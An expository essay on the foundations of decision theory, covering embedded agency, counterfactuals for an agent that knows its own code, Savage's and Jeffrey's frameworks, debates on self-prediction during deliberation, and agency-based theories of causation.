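# Agent-first ontology: should decision theory start from agents or from atoms?

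## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, given what it believes and wants. It uses the terms agent, observation, option and outcome. A complete physical description of a room gives the state of the matter in it and the laws by which that state changes, but nothing in the description is labeled an agent or a choice. Yet the people and machines that make choices are made of the same matter as everything else, so the two vocabularies have to fit the same events. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which vocabulary should come first.

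The disagreement is about ontology, the list of things a theory assumes to exist and uses to define everything else. A physics-first theory begins with a physical description that contains no agents and has to construct agents and choices from it. An agent-first theory begins with agents, their observations and their actions, and has to construct causes, consequences and physical law. The agent-first order is worth taking seriously, though less familiar, because choice has proved very hard to derive from a description that lacks it. A thought experiment shows where the difficulty lies.

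### The robot that runs its own code

A robot studies physics, examines itself and finds that it is a machine running a program, A. It also has to choose between two actions, X and Y. It thinks it can take either, compares them, and takes X. Later it runs A on another computer, gives it the same observations it had received before deciding, and gets the output X. It would get X every time, because the output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact. In what sense, then, was Y an option?

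The robot believed that both actions were open to it given the observations it actually had. Even if it would have taken Y after seeing something different, that does not show that this belief was true. Adding a random number generator to the program would not help much either. It would make Y physically possible, but the robot would not have chosen Y any more than a gambler chooses how a coin lands.

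The difficulty concerns counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Most counterfactuals describe a logically consistent situation, such as one in which somebody strikes a match that nobody actually struck. But a world in which program A receives those inputs and returns Y contains a contradiction, as does a world in which 7 plus 5 equals 13. To stay consistent with its earlier belief, the robot has to reason about a logically impossible world.

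It could instead give up the belief and grant that Y was never open. But the robot chose X by comparing what would follow from X with what would follow from Y, and if the second half of that comparison has no content, it is unclear what the robot was doing when it deliberated. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, show the same trouble in the arithmetic of probability. An agent that already knows its own behaviour gives probability zero to the action that it will not take. The chance of some benefit B given that action is then

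P(B | Y) = P(B and Y) / P(Y) = 0 / 0,

which has no value. So an agent with perfect knowledge of itself cannot, by the usual method, even work out what the rejected action was worth.

### Agents, policies and interventions

Both sides can accept a minimal definition of an agent as something that receives observations and acts, where the act may depend on the observations. An observation is whatever reaches the agent from the rest of the world, and an act is the one option the agent takes from those it has. An agent in this sense doesn't need to be conscious or have a human body.

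A policy is a function from what an agent has observed to what it does. If the robot can receive one of two observations and has two actions, it has four possible policies: always X, always Y, and the two that take a different action for each observation. With k possible observations and n actions, there are n^k policies. A program determines one policy, although many programs can determine the same one. Reading its own code is awkward for the robot because it seemed to have four policies to choose from, but the code determines only one.

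An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the standard example, a falling barometer needle is good evidence of rain, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather and does not change it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work on causation much of this literature uses, marks the difference with a "do" operator. P(rain | needle low) is high, while P(rain | do(needle low)) is just the ordinary chance of rain. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that the operator sets the chosen variable, updates everything causally downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. Decision theorists often treat an agent's act in the same way, as a variable that the agent sets freely, and ignore the act's own causes while they trace its effects. This is harmless for the barometer,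 because the finger really is outside it. But the robot's decision was caused by its program and its inputs, which are part of the world, and nothing outside the world set it.

The robot's story also mixes two kinds of description. "I see these observations, and I can do X or Y" is a first-person description, which gives one agent's standpoint in terms of what that agent observes and can do. "A machine at such a place runs program A, which on this input returns X" is a third-person description, which covers the whole world and singles out no standpoint. The third-person description contains no "can", and if two identical robots exist, it does not determine which of them is "I". The first-person description does not specify what the agent consists of.

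### Alexei outside the world, Emmy inside it

Much of decision theory avoids the robot's problem by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this dualist model with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

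In this setting, Alexei chooses the action a that gives the largest reward f(a), written arg max f(a). This definition works because f has a value for every action, including those Alexei never takes, so it also defines the counterfactuals. The best-known mathematical agent of this type is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy.

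Emmy is Demski and Garrabrant's other character, and she lives in the world that she is trying to improve. She is an embedded agent, a part of the world that she reasons about, and four things change for her:

- She has no well-defined channel of input and output, so there is no function waiting for her to choose its argument. Which action she takes is one more fact about the environment.
- She is smaller than her environment. She cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone a list of every way it might be. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from such a list and strikes out the possibilities that observation rules out, so Emmy has to reason in some other way.
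- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and may do it badly, for instance by altering the goals that she began with.
- She consists of parts like those of everything around her. The parts can change or work against one another, which an indivisible Alexei never has to worry about.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against reading these as four separate problems. For example, Emmy can modify herself because she has parts. An environment much larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her. It is then not obvious where her output enters the world, because the same decision is made in several places.

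### Two prisoners who think alike

The standard example of an agent with a copy is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms with no means of communication. Each must either cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
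| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its four payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls temptation (here 5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker's payoff (0). A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other player does, with 5 instead of 3 if she cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The twin condition adds that the two players will hardly ever choose differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) expresses that condition as a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities, that puts almost all its weight on universes in which both players follow the same policy.

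Three decision theories dominate the discussion of such cases. In evidential decision theory, the right act is the one you would most want to learn you had taken. In causal decision theory, it is the one with the best causal effects. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best result, taking into account everything in the world that computes that function.

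Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the player with probability q. The evidential calculation gives 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 5/7. A causal decision theorist objects that the player's choice has no influence on the other room. If the twin cooperates with probability p, that probability is the same whatever the player does. Defecting then yields 1 + 4p and cooperating yields 3p, so defecting is better for every p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, since cooperating is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce it. The functional decision theorist cooperates, but for a different reason from the evidential one. Both players compute the same function, so she compares only two outcomes, 3 for both and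 1 for both.

The three theories give the same advice when things correlate with an act only because the act causes them, as Yudkowsky and Soares show, and the dualist picture causes no problems for many everyday choices. The theories give different advice when the environment contains copies of the agent or good predictors of her. David Lewis observed in 1979 that the twin dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars.

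The dispute is partly about what the agent is. Someone who identifies herself with one body controls one prisoner, while someone who identifies herself with the shared reasoning controls both. A third-person description of the two rooms does not settle which of these the agent is. Functional decision theory also faces the robot's puzzle. If the players' function in fact returns "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, so to weigh defection a player has to imagine it returning something else. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory.

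### What "basic" can mean

A term is basic, or primitive, in a theory if the theory does not define it in other terms. But people who call agents basic may be making any of three claims, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

Something is basic in the metaphysical sense if it exists without being composed of or dependent on anything else. It is basic in the definitional sense if the other terms get their meaning from it. What is basic in one of these senses need not be basic in the other. A physicist can explain the word "temperature" by what thermometers read and still hold that a gas consists only of moving molecules. Something is basic in the modelling sense if the builder of a particular model chooses to take it as given. Someone drawing a railway map, for example, can take stations as given without having a view on what a station ultimately is.

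Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formalism for describing what an agent could do, are agent-first in the modelling sense but not in the metaphysical sense. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines a frame as a set of ways the agent can be, a set of ways the environment can be, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. Garrabrant takes the agent's freedom to choose among its options as given and derives versions of inputs, outputs and time from it. But a frame adds a first-person perspective to a third-person set of possible worlds, and its division into agent and environment is one of many ways to divide up those worlds. The formalism does not assume that this division is a feature of the world itself, so a proof that fundamental physics contains no agents would not affect it.

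These senses are easy to confuse. *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a question posted on the LessWrong forum, complains that people seem to assume that quarks and agents are both fundamental but, when pressed, insist that only quarks are real, without explaining how to construct an agent out of quarks. Distinguishing the senses removes the apparent contradiction, because someone can take agents as given in a model while holding that quarks are all there is. But anyone who says that agents are really arrangements of quarks still has to describe which arrangements, and one person who replied to the question conceded that nobody had a crisp description.

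### Three questions for any account

An account of agents in a physical world therefore has to specify what it takes as basic and in which of the three senses, what it derives from that, and what happens to its definitions when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

The first two questions are easy to answer for Alexei's model. Actions, observations and the function that connects them are basic, and the best action follows from them. The third question has no answer because the model gives Alexei no location in the game. A bare physical description has the opposite problem. It includes the robot from the start as one more arrangement of matter, and the robot's output X follows from the laws and the initial state, but the description contains no definition of "option" under which Y was one.

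## What decision theories have taken as basic: Savage, Jeffrey and Demski

Two classic foundations for decision theory treat acts differently. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage put acts in a separate category from the facts that the agent is uncertain about. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated an act as one more proposition about the world, with a probability like any other. Savage's agent resembles Alexei, who is not part of the game he plays, while Jeffrey's is closer to Emmy, who has beliefs about her own behaviour.

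### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Savage starts from a set of states and a set of outcomes. A state settles every relevant fact that the agent does not control, and an outcome includes everything she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's own example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

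| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| **Break it into a saucer** | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

He also takes the agent's preferences among acts as given. Savage proved that if these preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P on the states, and one utility function u on the outcomes (apart from the choice of zero and unit), such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility

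U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. (His axioms in fact require infinitely many states, and the sum then becomes an integral.) Probability and utility are therefore derived in this theory, and the ranking of acts is basic.

The proof relies on imaginary choices. To find out whether the cook thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, Savage asks whether she would rather win a prize if it is good or the same prize if it is rotten. To compare two outcomes, he asks her to choose between an act that yields the first in every state and an act that yields the second in every state. Savage admits these constant acts along with every other function from states to outcomes. The cook's table has six outcomes and two states, which makes 36 functions, and she can perform only three of them. One of the six constant acts yields "five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted"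 in both states. The cook has to rank this act even though its outcome is impossible if the sixth egg is rotten, since the other five are in the omelette and there is no good egg left to waste. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which generalise tables of this kind, need only the rows for acts that the agent can really perform.

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, treats Savage's states, outcomes and acts as three kinds of proposition and denies that these categories are a claim about what exists. Within a decision problem, states receive probabilities, outcomes receive utilities, and acts receive only the expected utilities that follow from these. A proposition that describes an act in one problem can describe a state in another. If Levi is right, Savage's acts are basic only in the modelling sense.

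### Small worlds

A state that settled everything relevant would have to cover the rest of the agent's life, because even the value of an omelette depends on who comes to breakfast. Savage called such a complete description the grand world and did not expect anyone to reason with it. People instead use small worlds, such as the cook's table, which ignore most distinctions. A small-world outcome is therefore itself a gamble on facts that the small world leaves out.

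Savage hoped that a well-chosen small world would give the same answers as the grand world, but he noticed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and a taxi voucher is worth twice as much to her on a rainy day as on a dry one. She will be indifferent between getting one voucher if it rains and two if it stays dry. If we model her choices with two states, rain and dry, and with numbers of vouchers as outcomes, Savage's method requires a voucher to have the same value in both states. Her indifference then implies a probability of 2/3 for rain, since 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. The model fits every choice she makes between vouchers, even though her actual probability for rain is 1/2.

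Outcomes described in too little detail can distort the probabilities. The obvious fix is to describe them more fully, as "a voucher on a rainy day" and "a voucher on a dry day". But Savage's theory then needs a constant act that delivers a voucher on a rainy day even when the day is dry. That act is impossible, as are many others the theory would require.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey gives up the three categories. The agent's beliefs and preferences both concern propositions, which she can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition has a probability, and every proposition except the contradiction has a desirability, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I break the egg into the bowl". The agent does not have to rank a voucher on a rainy day that is dry, because a contradiction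 has no desirability.

One rule connects the two quantities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose A has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, while B has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. Then "A or B" has desirability (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. This is below the midpoint of 5 because B is more likely than A.

The same rule applies to acts. An act A is equivalent to "A and S, or A and not S" for any proposition S, so its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those two cases, weighted by P(S | A) and P(not S | A). These weights depend on what the act is evidence for, which is why Jeffrey's theory is the standard form of evidential decision theory. The evidential calculation for the twin prisoner's dilemma used weights of this kind.

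Jeffrey's framework needs fewer imaginary choices than Savage's, but it extracts less from the choices it has. Let C be the only alternative to A and B, with probability 0.5 and desirability −4. A second set of numbers then fits the same preferences:

| | Probability | Desirability | Other probability | Other desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 6.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
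| C | 0.5 | −4 | 0.4 | −5 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.33 |
| A or C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0.7 | −2.86 |

Both assignments obey the averaging rule and rank all the propositions in the same order, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences whether she gives A a probability of 0.2 or 0.3. The ambiguity disappears only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Otherwise, anyone who wants definite probabilities has to take some of the agent's beliefs as basic alongside her preferences.

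The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms under which preferences among propositions have a representation of this type. One axiom requires that if the agent prefers A to an incompatible B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. Another lets us compare probabilities. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and a third proposition C is incompatible with both and either more desirable or less desirable than both. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable, then A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every such C.

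Bolker also assumes that the algebra of propositions is atomless, which means that any proposition other than the contradiction divides into two more specific ones. A complete possible world would be a proposition too specific to divide, so an atomless algebra contains none. For example, if a dart lands on a line one metre long and we ignore differences of zero length, "It lands in the left half" divides into two quarters, each quarter divides again, and so on without end. "It lands at exactly 0.5 metres" would be specific enough to be a world, but it has zero length, so the algebra does not distinguish it from the contradiction. The theory works without complete worlds because its averaging rule relates the desirabilities of propositions directly to one another, without using the desirability of a point.

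### Demski's case against utility on worlds

Abram Demski, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, built an argument about the starting point of decision theory on this feature of Jeffrey's framework. Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), attacks a view that he calls reductive utility and thinks many people hold without stating it. It combines three claims:

- The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe.
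- Her preferences are a function from those configurations to numbers.
- A computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

A person who cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski answers this physics-first account of preference with an example about a button. Pushing the button is worth 10, whichever day the agent does it, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. A program that calculates the utility of a world to within 1 has to stop after reading finitely many digits. If every digit is 0, the program stops after some number N of them and prints a value near −10. But it would read the same N zeros, and print the same value, in a world where the agent pushes the button on day N + 1, which is worth 10.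 So no program can calculate this utility function, although the preference is easy to state and does not seem irrational.

A defender of reductive utility may reply that this is an advantage, since the button leads to a paradox. On any given day the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if she always waits she ends up with −10. Demski thinks the preference is legitimate and gives up the utility function on worlds. He starts from the agent's standpoint and assigns both beliefs and values to events, meaning anything she can think about. Tables and quarks have the same status, because she infers both from her experience. The values of events must obey the averaging rule, but she does not calculate them from the values of worlds, and there need not be any worlds.

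Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on. The expected value is 0 at the start. After one day without a push, the probability that she will ever push falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3; after two days they are 1/5 and −6. She can do this arithmetic without examining an infinite string. Since pushing now is worth 10, she will push at once. Demski claims only that an agent can update its expectations sensibly even when no program could calculate its preferences from complete worlds, not that this resolves the paradox. His preferred version replaces fixed axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It requires only that the agent's expectations should not be too easy to exploit with a series of bets. Demski acknowledges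 that an agent of that kind might procrastinate for ever while always expecting to stop.

### Objections to Demski's argument

The most damaging reply came from a reviewer who agreed that an agent should not have to rewrite her preferences whenever physics changes. The reviewer thought that Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution, because they do not specify the language of the propositions or how desirabilities respond to observation. The reviewer also saw no need to abandon utility functions, since they can take high-level descriptions as input and the agent can later learn the microscopic physics as a more detailed model of the same things. Demski answered that people have no single high-level description to which their values attach. Someone who thinks partly as an economist and partly as a hippie has to work out how the two sets of values fit together, and may never reach a final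 list of entities. The reviewer replied that this describes how human preferences change but does not show what ideal preferences look like.

The same reviewer showed that values on events can be as hard to calculate as values on worlds. In the reviewer's example, coin flips determine a random program, and the agent pushes the button on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. It is easy to simulate any finite number of days. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, an uncomputable number. So the gradual updating in Demski's example depended on a convenient choice of probabilities.

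Demski hoped that logical induction would deal with such cases, but the reviewer was not convinced. Elsewhere in the discussion, Demski argued that an agent's probability for "some day" need not equal the infinite sum of her probabilities for the separate days, because she could only ever check finitely many of them. That would remove the need to calculate Chaitin's constant. But Bolker's theorem assumes that the algebra has infinite disjunctions and that preferences are continuous along them, so Demski seems to need a weaker theory than the one he cites.

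Another commenter thought that the button example used a bad model. If only the button matters, they said, there are two possibilities, pushed and never pushed, and the utility function on them is trivial. Demski replied that the agent never observes either of these. She observes only whether she has pushed the button today, which a two-element model cannot represent. The commenter's model makes the values easy to calculate but the probabilities harder.

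A further objection was that people imagine outcomes and weigh them by how likely they are, which is closer to ordinary expected utility than to Jeffrey's theory. Demski replied by returning to Savage's small worlds. The outcomes people imagine are simplified and never settle everything they care about. People extend these outcomes when they prove too crude, and try to keep them consistent with one another. He thinks a theory of this practice would look very much like Jeffrey's. This seems to be his best argument, and it does not depend on computability.

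Demski later conceded that the post did not make a case against utility functions as such. Any ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function can be converted into Jeffrey's terms, so the event-based framework is the more general of the two. He said he had combined three separate claims into a false dichotomy: that beliefs can attach directly to events, that values can too, and that uncomputable utilities seem less strange once they do.

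### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own act

If acts are ordinary propositions, an agent has a probability for each of her own acts, even while she is deciding. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reject this consequence. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of her options from the strong thesis that she assigns them no probabilities. Only the strong thesis conflicts with Jeffrey's theory.

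Levi uses bets to argue that an agent has no probabilities for the options she is choosing between. Let a be worth 8 to her and b worth 5, and offer her a bet that pays 1 if she chooses a. She now has four options, since she can take or refuse the bet with either act. If the bet's price is 0.99, choosing a and taking the bet is worth 8.01, compared with 8 for a alone and at most 5 for anything that includes b. Taking the bet and choosing a is also best at every other price below 1, and at a price of exactly 1 she loses nothing by it. If her probability for a is the highest rate at which she would bet on it, then that probability is 1, and she is certain that she will choose a. Levi holds that an act is not an option for an agent who is certain she will not perform it, so a is her only option and therefore her best one. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so principles of rational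 choice would never exclude anything. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take the bet together with the act a does not show that the agent would take the bet considered alone. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate unless he is sure he will change lanes. Levi answers that a bet on one's own act cannot be considered alone during deliberation, because the agent controls both the bet and the act. Rabinowicz had anticipated this answer and largely accepts it. He concludes that betting rates fail to measure belief when the offer of a bet affects the event being bet on. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives an example that does not involve deliberation. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight,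 but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

This reply is convincing, and Levi's own text leaves room for it. He says that his argument holds only if probabilities are betting rates, and he allows that an agent could have another kind of probability for her acts, though he thinks it would be useless to her. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, accordingly regard much of the dispute as terminological. The strong thesis is true if a credence is by definition a disposition to bet, as in a model derived from Frank Ramsey, but the thesis is false in a trivial extension of that model.

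Hájek also attacks the steps that do not involve betting. He argues that a rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may be deliberating because she has not yet worked out which option is rational. Someone who is certain to order the red wine is also still able to order the white.

The question of usefulness is more substantial. In 1977 Spohn argued that a decision maker picks the act she likes best however probable it is, so a theory of decision has no reason to include that probability. Rabinowicz thinks such probabilities could at least help her to spend less time on options that she is unlikely to take. He also points to Death in Damascus, a story in which Death has predicted where a traveller will go and waits for him there. Causal decision theory can evaluate the traveller's options with a formula that Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability,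 and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives as

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. The formula contains no probability for the act A. But suppose that Death predicts correctly nine times in ten, that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that the traveller thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability x. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. Going to Aleppo is worth 0.9 − 0.8x and going to Damascus is worth 0.1 + 0.8x. If x is 0.8, Damascus looks better, by 0.74 to 0.26. As the traveller inclines towards Damascus, x falls, and below 0.5 Aleppo looks better again. His opinion about his own act changes what each act is worth to him, so Spohn's premise fails for causal decision theory in this case.

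A defender of the strong thesis can refuse to let the traveller assign a probability to Death's location either. In fact, the thesis commits her to this. If an event E is more likely given A than given not-A, then, as Rabinowicz notes,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 if the player does and 0.1 if she does not. If the player gives her twin a 0.7 chance of cooperating, she is committed to a chance of 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, that she will cooperate herself. So if she may not assign a probability to her own cooperation, she may not assign one to her twin's either. Levi accepts this kind of consequence and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. This is a serious drawback, since the strong thesis then forbids an agent's beliefs about other people merely because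 they resemble or predict her.

The philosopher James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, thinks an agent's beliefs about her acts help to cause those acts but not to justify them, because a belief that one will do something tends to make itself true. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, infers that a deliberating agent is free to believe what she wants about her own immediate acts. By making up her mind, she creates evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between her act and the state of the world. So she can have probabilities for her acts, but no evidence settles in advance what they must be. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim, weaker than Levi's, that if an agent is free to choose, her act cannot always be predicted, even from full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not choose at random.

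### Acts as a category or as propositions

Levi concludes that if a deliberating agent should assign no probabilities to her acts, Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable, because it assigns a probability to every proposition. His objection doesn't apply to theories such as Savage's, which evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option and need no probability for the option itself. If he is right, anyone describing a decision problem has to mark certain propositions as acts before assigning any probabilities. Rabinowicz suggests a smaller repair, in which the agent has probabilities for consequences given her acts but none for the acts themselves. He admits that this would require weaker axioms, and that acts are hard to exempt in a framework that treats them like any other propositions.

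If Hájek, Joyce and Rabinowicz are right, the agent can regard her own behaviour as part of the world and assign probabilities to it, as agents do in some formal models of embedded agency. This suits Emmy, but it does not derive her options from anything. "I break the egg into the bowl" and "the egg is rotten" belong to the same algebra, and their probabilities and desirabilities do not determine which of them she can make true.

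The two positions differ most clearly over the robot that has read its own code and is certain that it will not take Y. Levi holds that Y is no longer an option. Hájek holds that an agent can be certain she will not do something and still be able to do it. He would take conditional probabilities as primitive instead of defining them by a ratio, which avoids the 0 / 0 that blocked the robot's comparison. He still needs an account of "able", and Jeffrey's framework does not contain one, because it defines an act as a proposition the agent can make true without defining "can".

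## Defining causation by what an agent can do

Jeffrey's theory relies on the phrase "can make true" without defining it. Some philosophers of causation would leave it undefined on purpose, because they take an agent's ability to bring things about as basic and use it to define cause and effect.

The suggestion comes from Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. Ramsey thought of a law of nature as a rule for forming expectations, such as "if I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G". Beebee (2015), in *Causation, projection, inference and agency*, quotes his view that events follow one another with a good deal of regularity and that the world has no further feature called causal necessity. But regularity alone does not separate causes from effects, since each can be an equally good sign of the other. Ramsey traced the difference to deliberation. He took the past to be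 what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. Someone deciding whether to water her garden can find out whether it rained yesterday without knowing what she will decide, but she cannot find out whether the soil will be wet tonight that way.

Price (1992) argues in *The Direction of Causation* that people treat their own acts as statistically independent of everything except what they come to call the effects of those acts. On this view, agents project the direction of causation onto the world, and it runs from past to future because their deliberation does.

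### Causes as means for a free agent

Huw Price and Peter Menzies turned Ramsey's suggestion into a definition in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, they hold that an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. They measure effectiveness by B's "agent probability" given A, which is the chance B would have if the agent chose to bring about A, supposing that A begins with her free act. If this is higher than B's ordinary probability, A causes B. Pushing a barometer needle down does not make rain likelier, so the needle does not cause rain.

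The title refers to colour. On one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Menzies and Price thought that causation is related to agents as colour is related to observers, and they answered objections by adapting replies that philosophers had already given about colour.

One objection is that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price reply that everyone learns what bringing something about is by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as people can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, compares this experience to the "teaching experience" an employer asks for, which means having taught rather than having watched someone teach.

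This reply answers the objection that nobody could ever learn the concept, but it doesn't explain what a world must contain in order to contain causes, because such an explanation must also account for agency. Price agrees, and compares using agency for this purpose to making bricks from a special kind of brick. So the 1993 theory can treat agency as basic to the definition of causation, but not as metaphysically basic.

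Price now prefers to give up the definition and ask why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. Our ancestors had to be agents for that to happen, but they did not need a concept of agency, so a theorist can describe their actions in causal language without circularity. This avoids the objection, but it explains where the concept of causation came from and no longer defines causation.

Another problem is that some causes are beyond any agent's control. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price reply that when an agent can use one event to bring about another, this is because of intrinsic features of the situation that are not themselves causal. If a situation that nobody can manipulate has similar features, we may infer that it contains a causal relation too. In their example, the situation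 that an agent can manipulate is a seismologist's model of moving plates.

The philosopher James Woodward objects that small models often fail to scale up, because processes that are negligible in the laboratory can become important over hundreds of kilometres. A model resembles the real fault in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the resemblance is itself causal. Menzies and Price could have said instead that an earthquake would follow if someone were able to move the plates, but they rejected that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it explains little about the very early universe. The universe was then too hot for atoms, let alone agents, so it is hard to know what action we should imagine someone taking.

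Price answers that Woodward has the same problem, since he too believes in causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, and that whatever justifies Woodward's inference would also justify Price's. This is a fair point about evidence. But Woodward never promised to define causation in non-causal terms, so he can appeal to similar causal processes. Menzies and Price did promise this in 1993, so they could not make the same appeal, and their original reply fails. Price's later version does not attempt such a definition, so he can use Woodward's answer.

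If causes are means for agents, it may also seem that nothing caused anything before agents existed. Menzies and Price answer that sunsets were red before any animal could see, because we apply our actual standard of redness to the distant past. We can do the same with our standard of causation. This answers the objection as stated, but leaves open whether different agents would have different standards. Menzies and Price thought they would not, because agents with weaker or stronger powers would extend the concept by analogy to things they could not reach, and would end up with the same causes. The only exception would be beings with no power to act, such as the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined, which would have no concept of causation.

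### Agents who face the other way in time

Price has since changed his mind about this. He imagines agents in a region of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow of time points the other way. They remember what we call the future and act on what we call the past, so they would call our effects causes. He compares "cause" with "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but people on each side of a border correctly use the word for those on the other side.

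Price's general description of a deliberating agent does not depend on this science fiction. A deliberator divides matters into those she thinks she can decide, directly or indirectly, and those she holds fixed. She holds fixed anything she knows or could find out before choosing, because she cannot think both that she knows something is so and that she can decide whether it is. This is close to the weak thesis that Rabinowicz distinguished, on which a deliberating agent is not certain of her own choice. On Price's description, once the robot that has read its own code has proved that it will take X, it can no longer deliberate about X and Y.

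People who hold different things fixed will disagree about causes. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we do not blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because we hold the stranger's behaviour fixed. Someone who regarded the visit as a serious possibility might judge otherwise. Price also describes a distant region that we can reach only through one of two wormholes, which reverse the order of time relative to each other. What we could bring about by acting there would depend on which wormhole we used, so he doubts that our concept of causation has a definite direction in that region.

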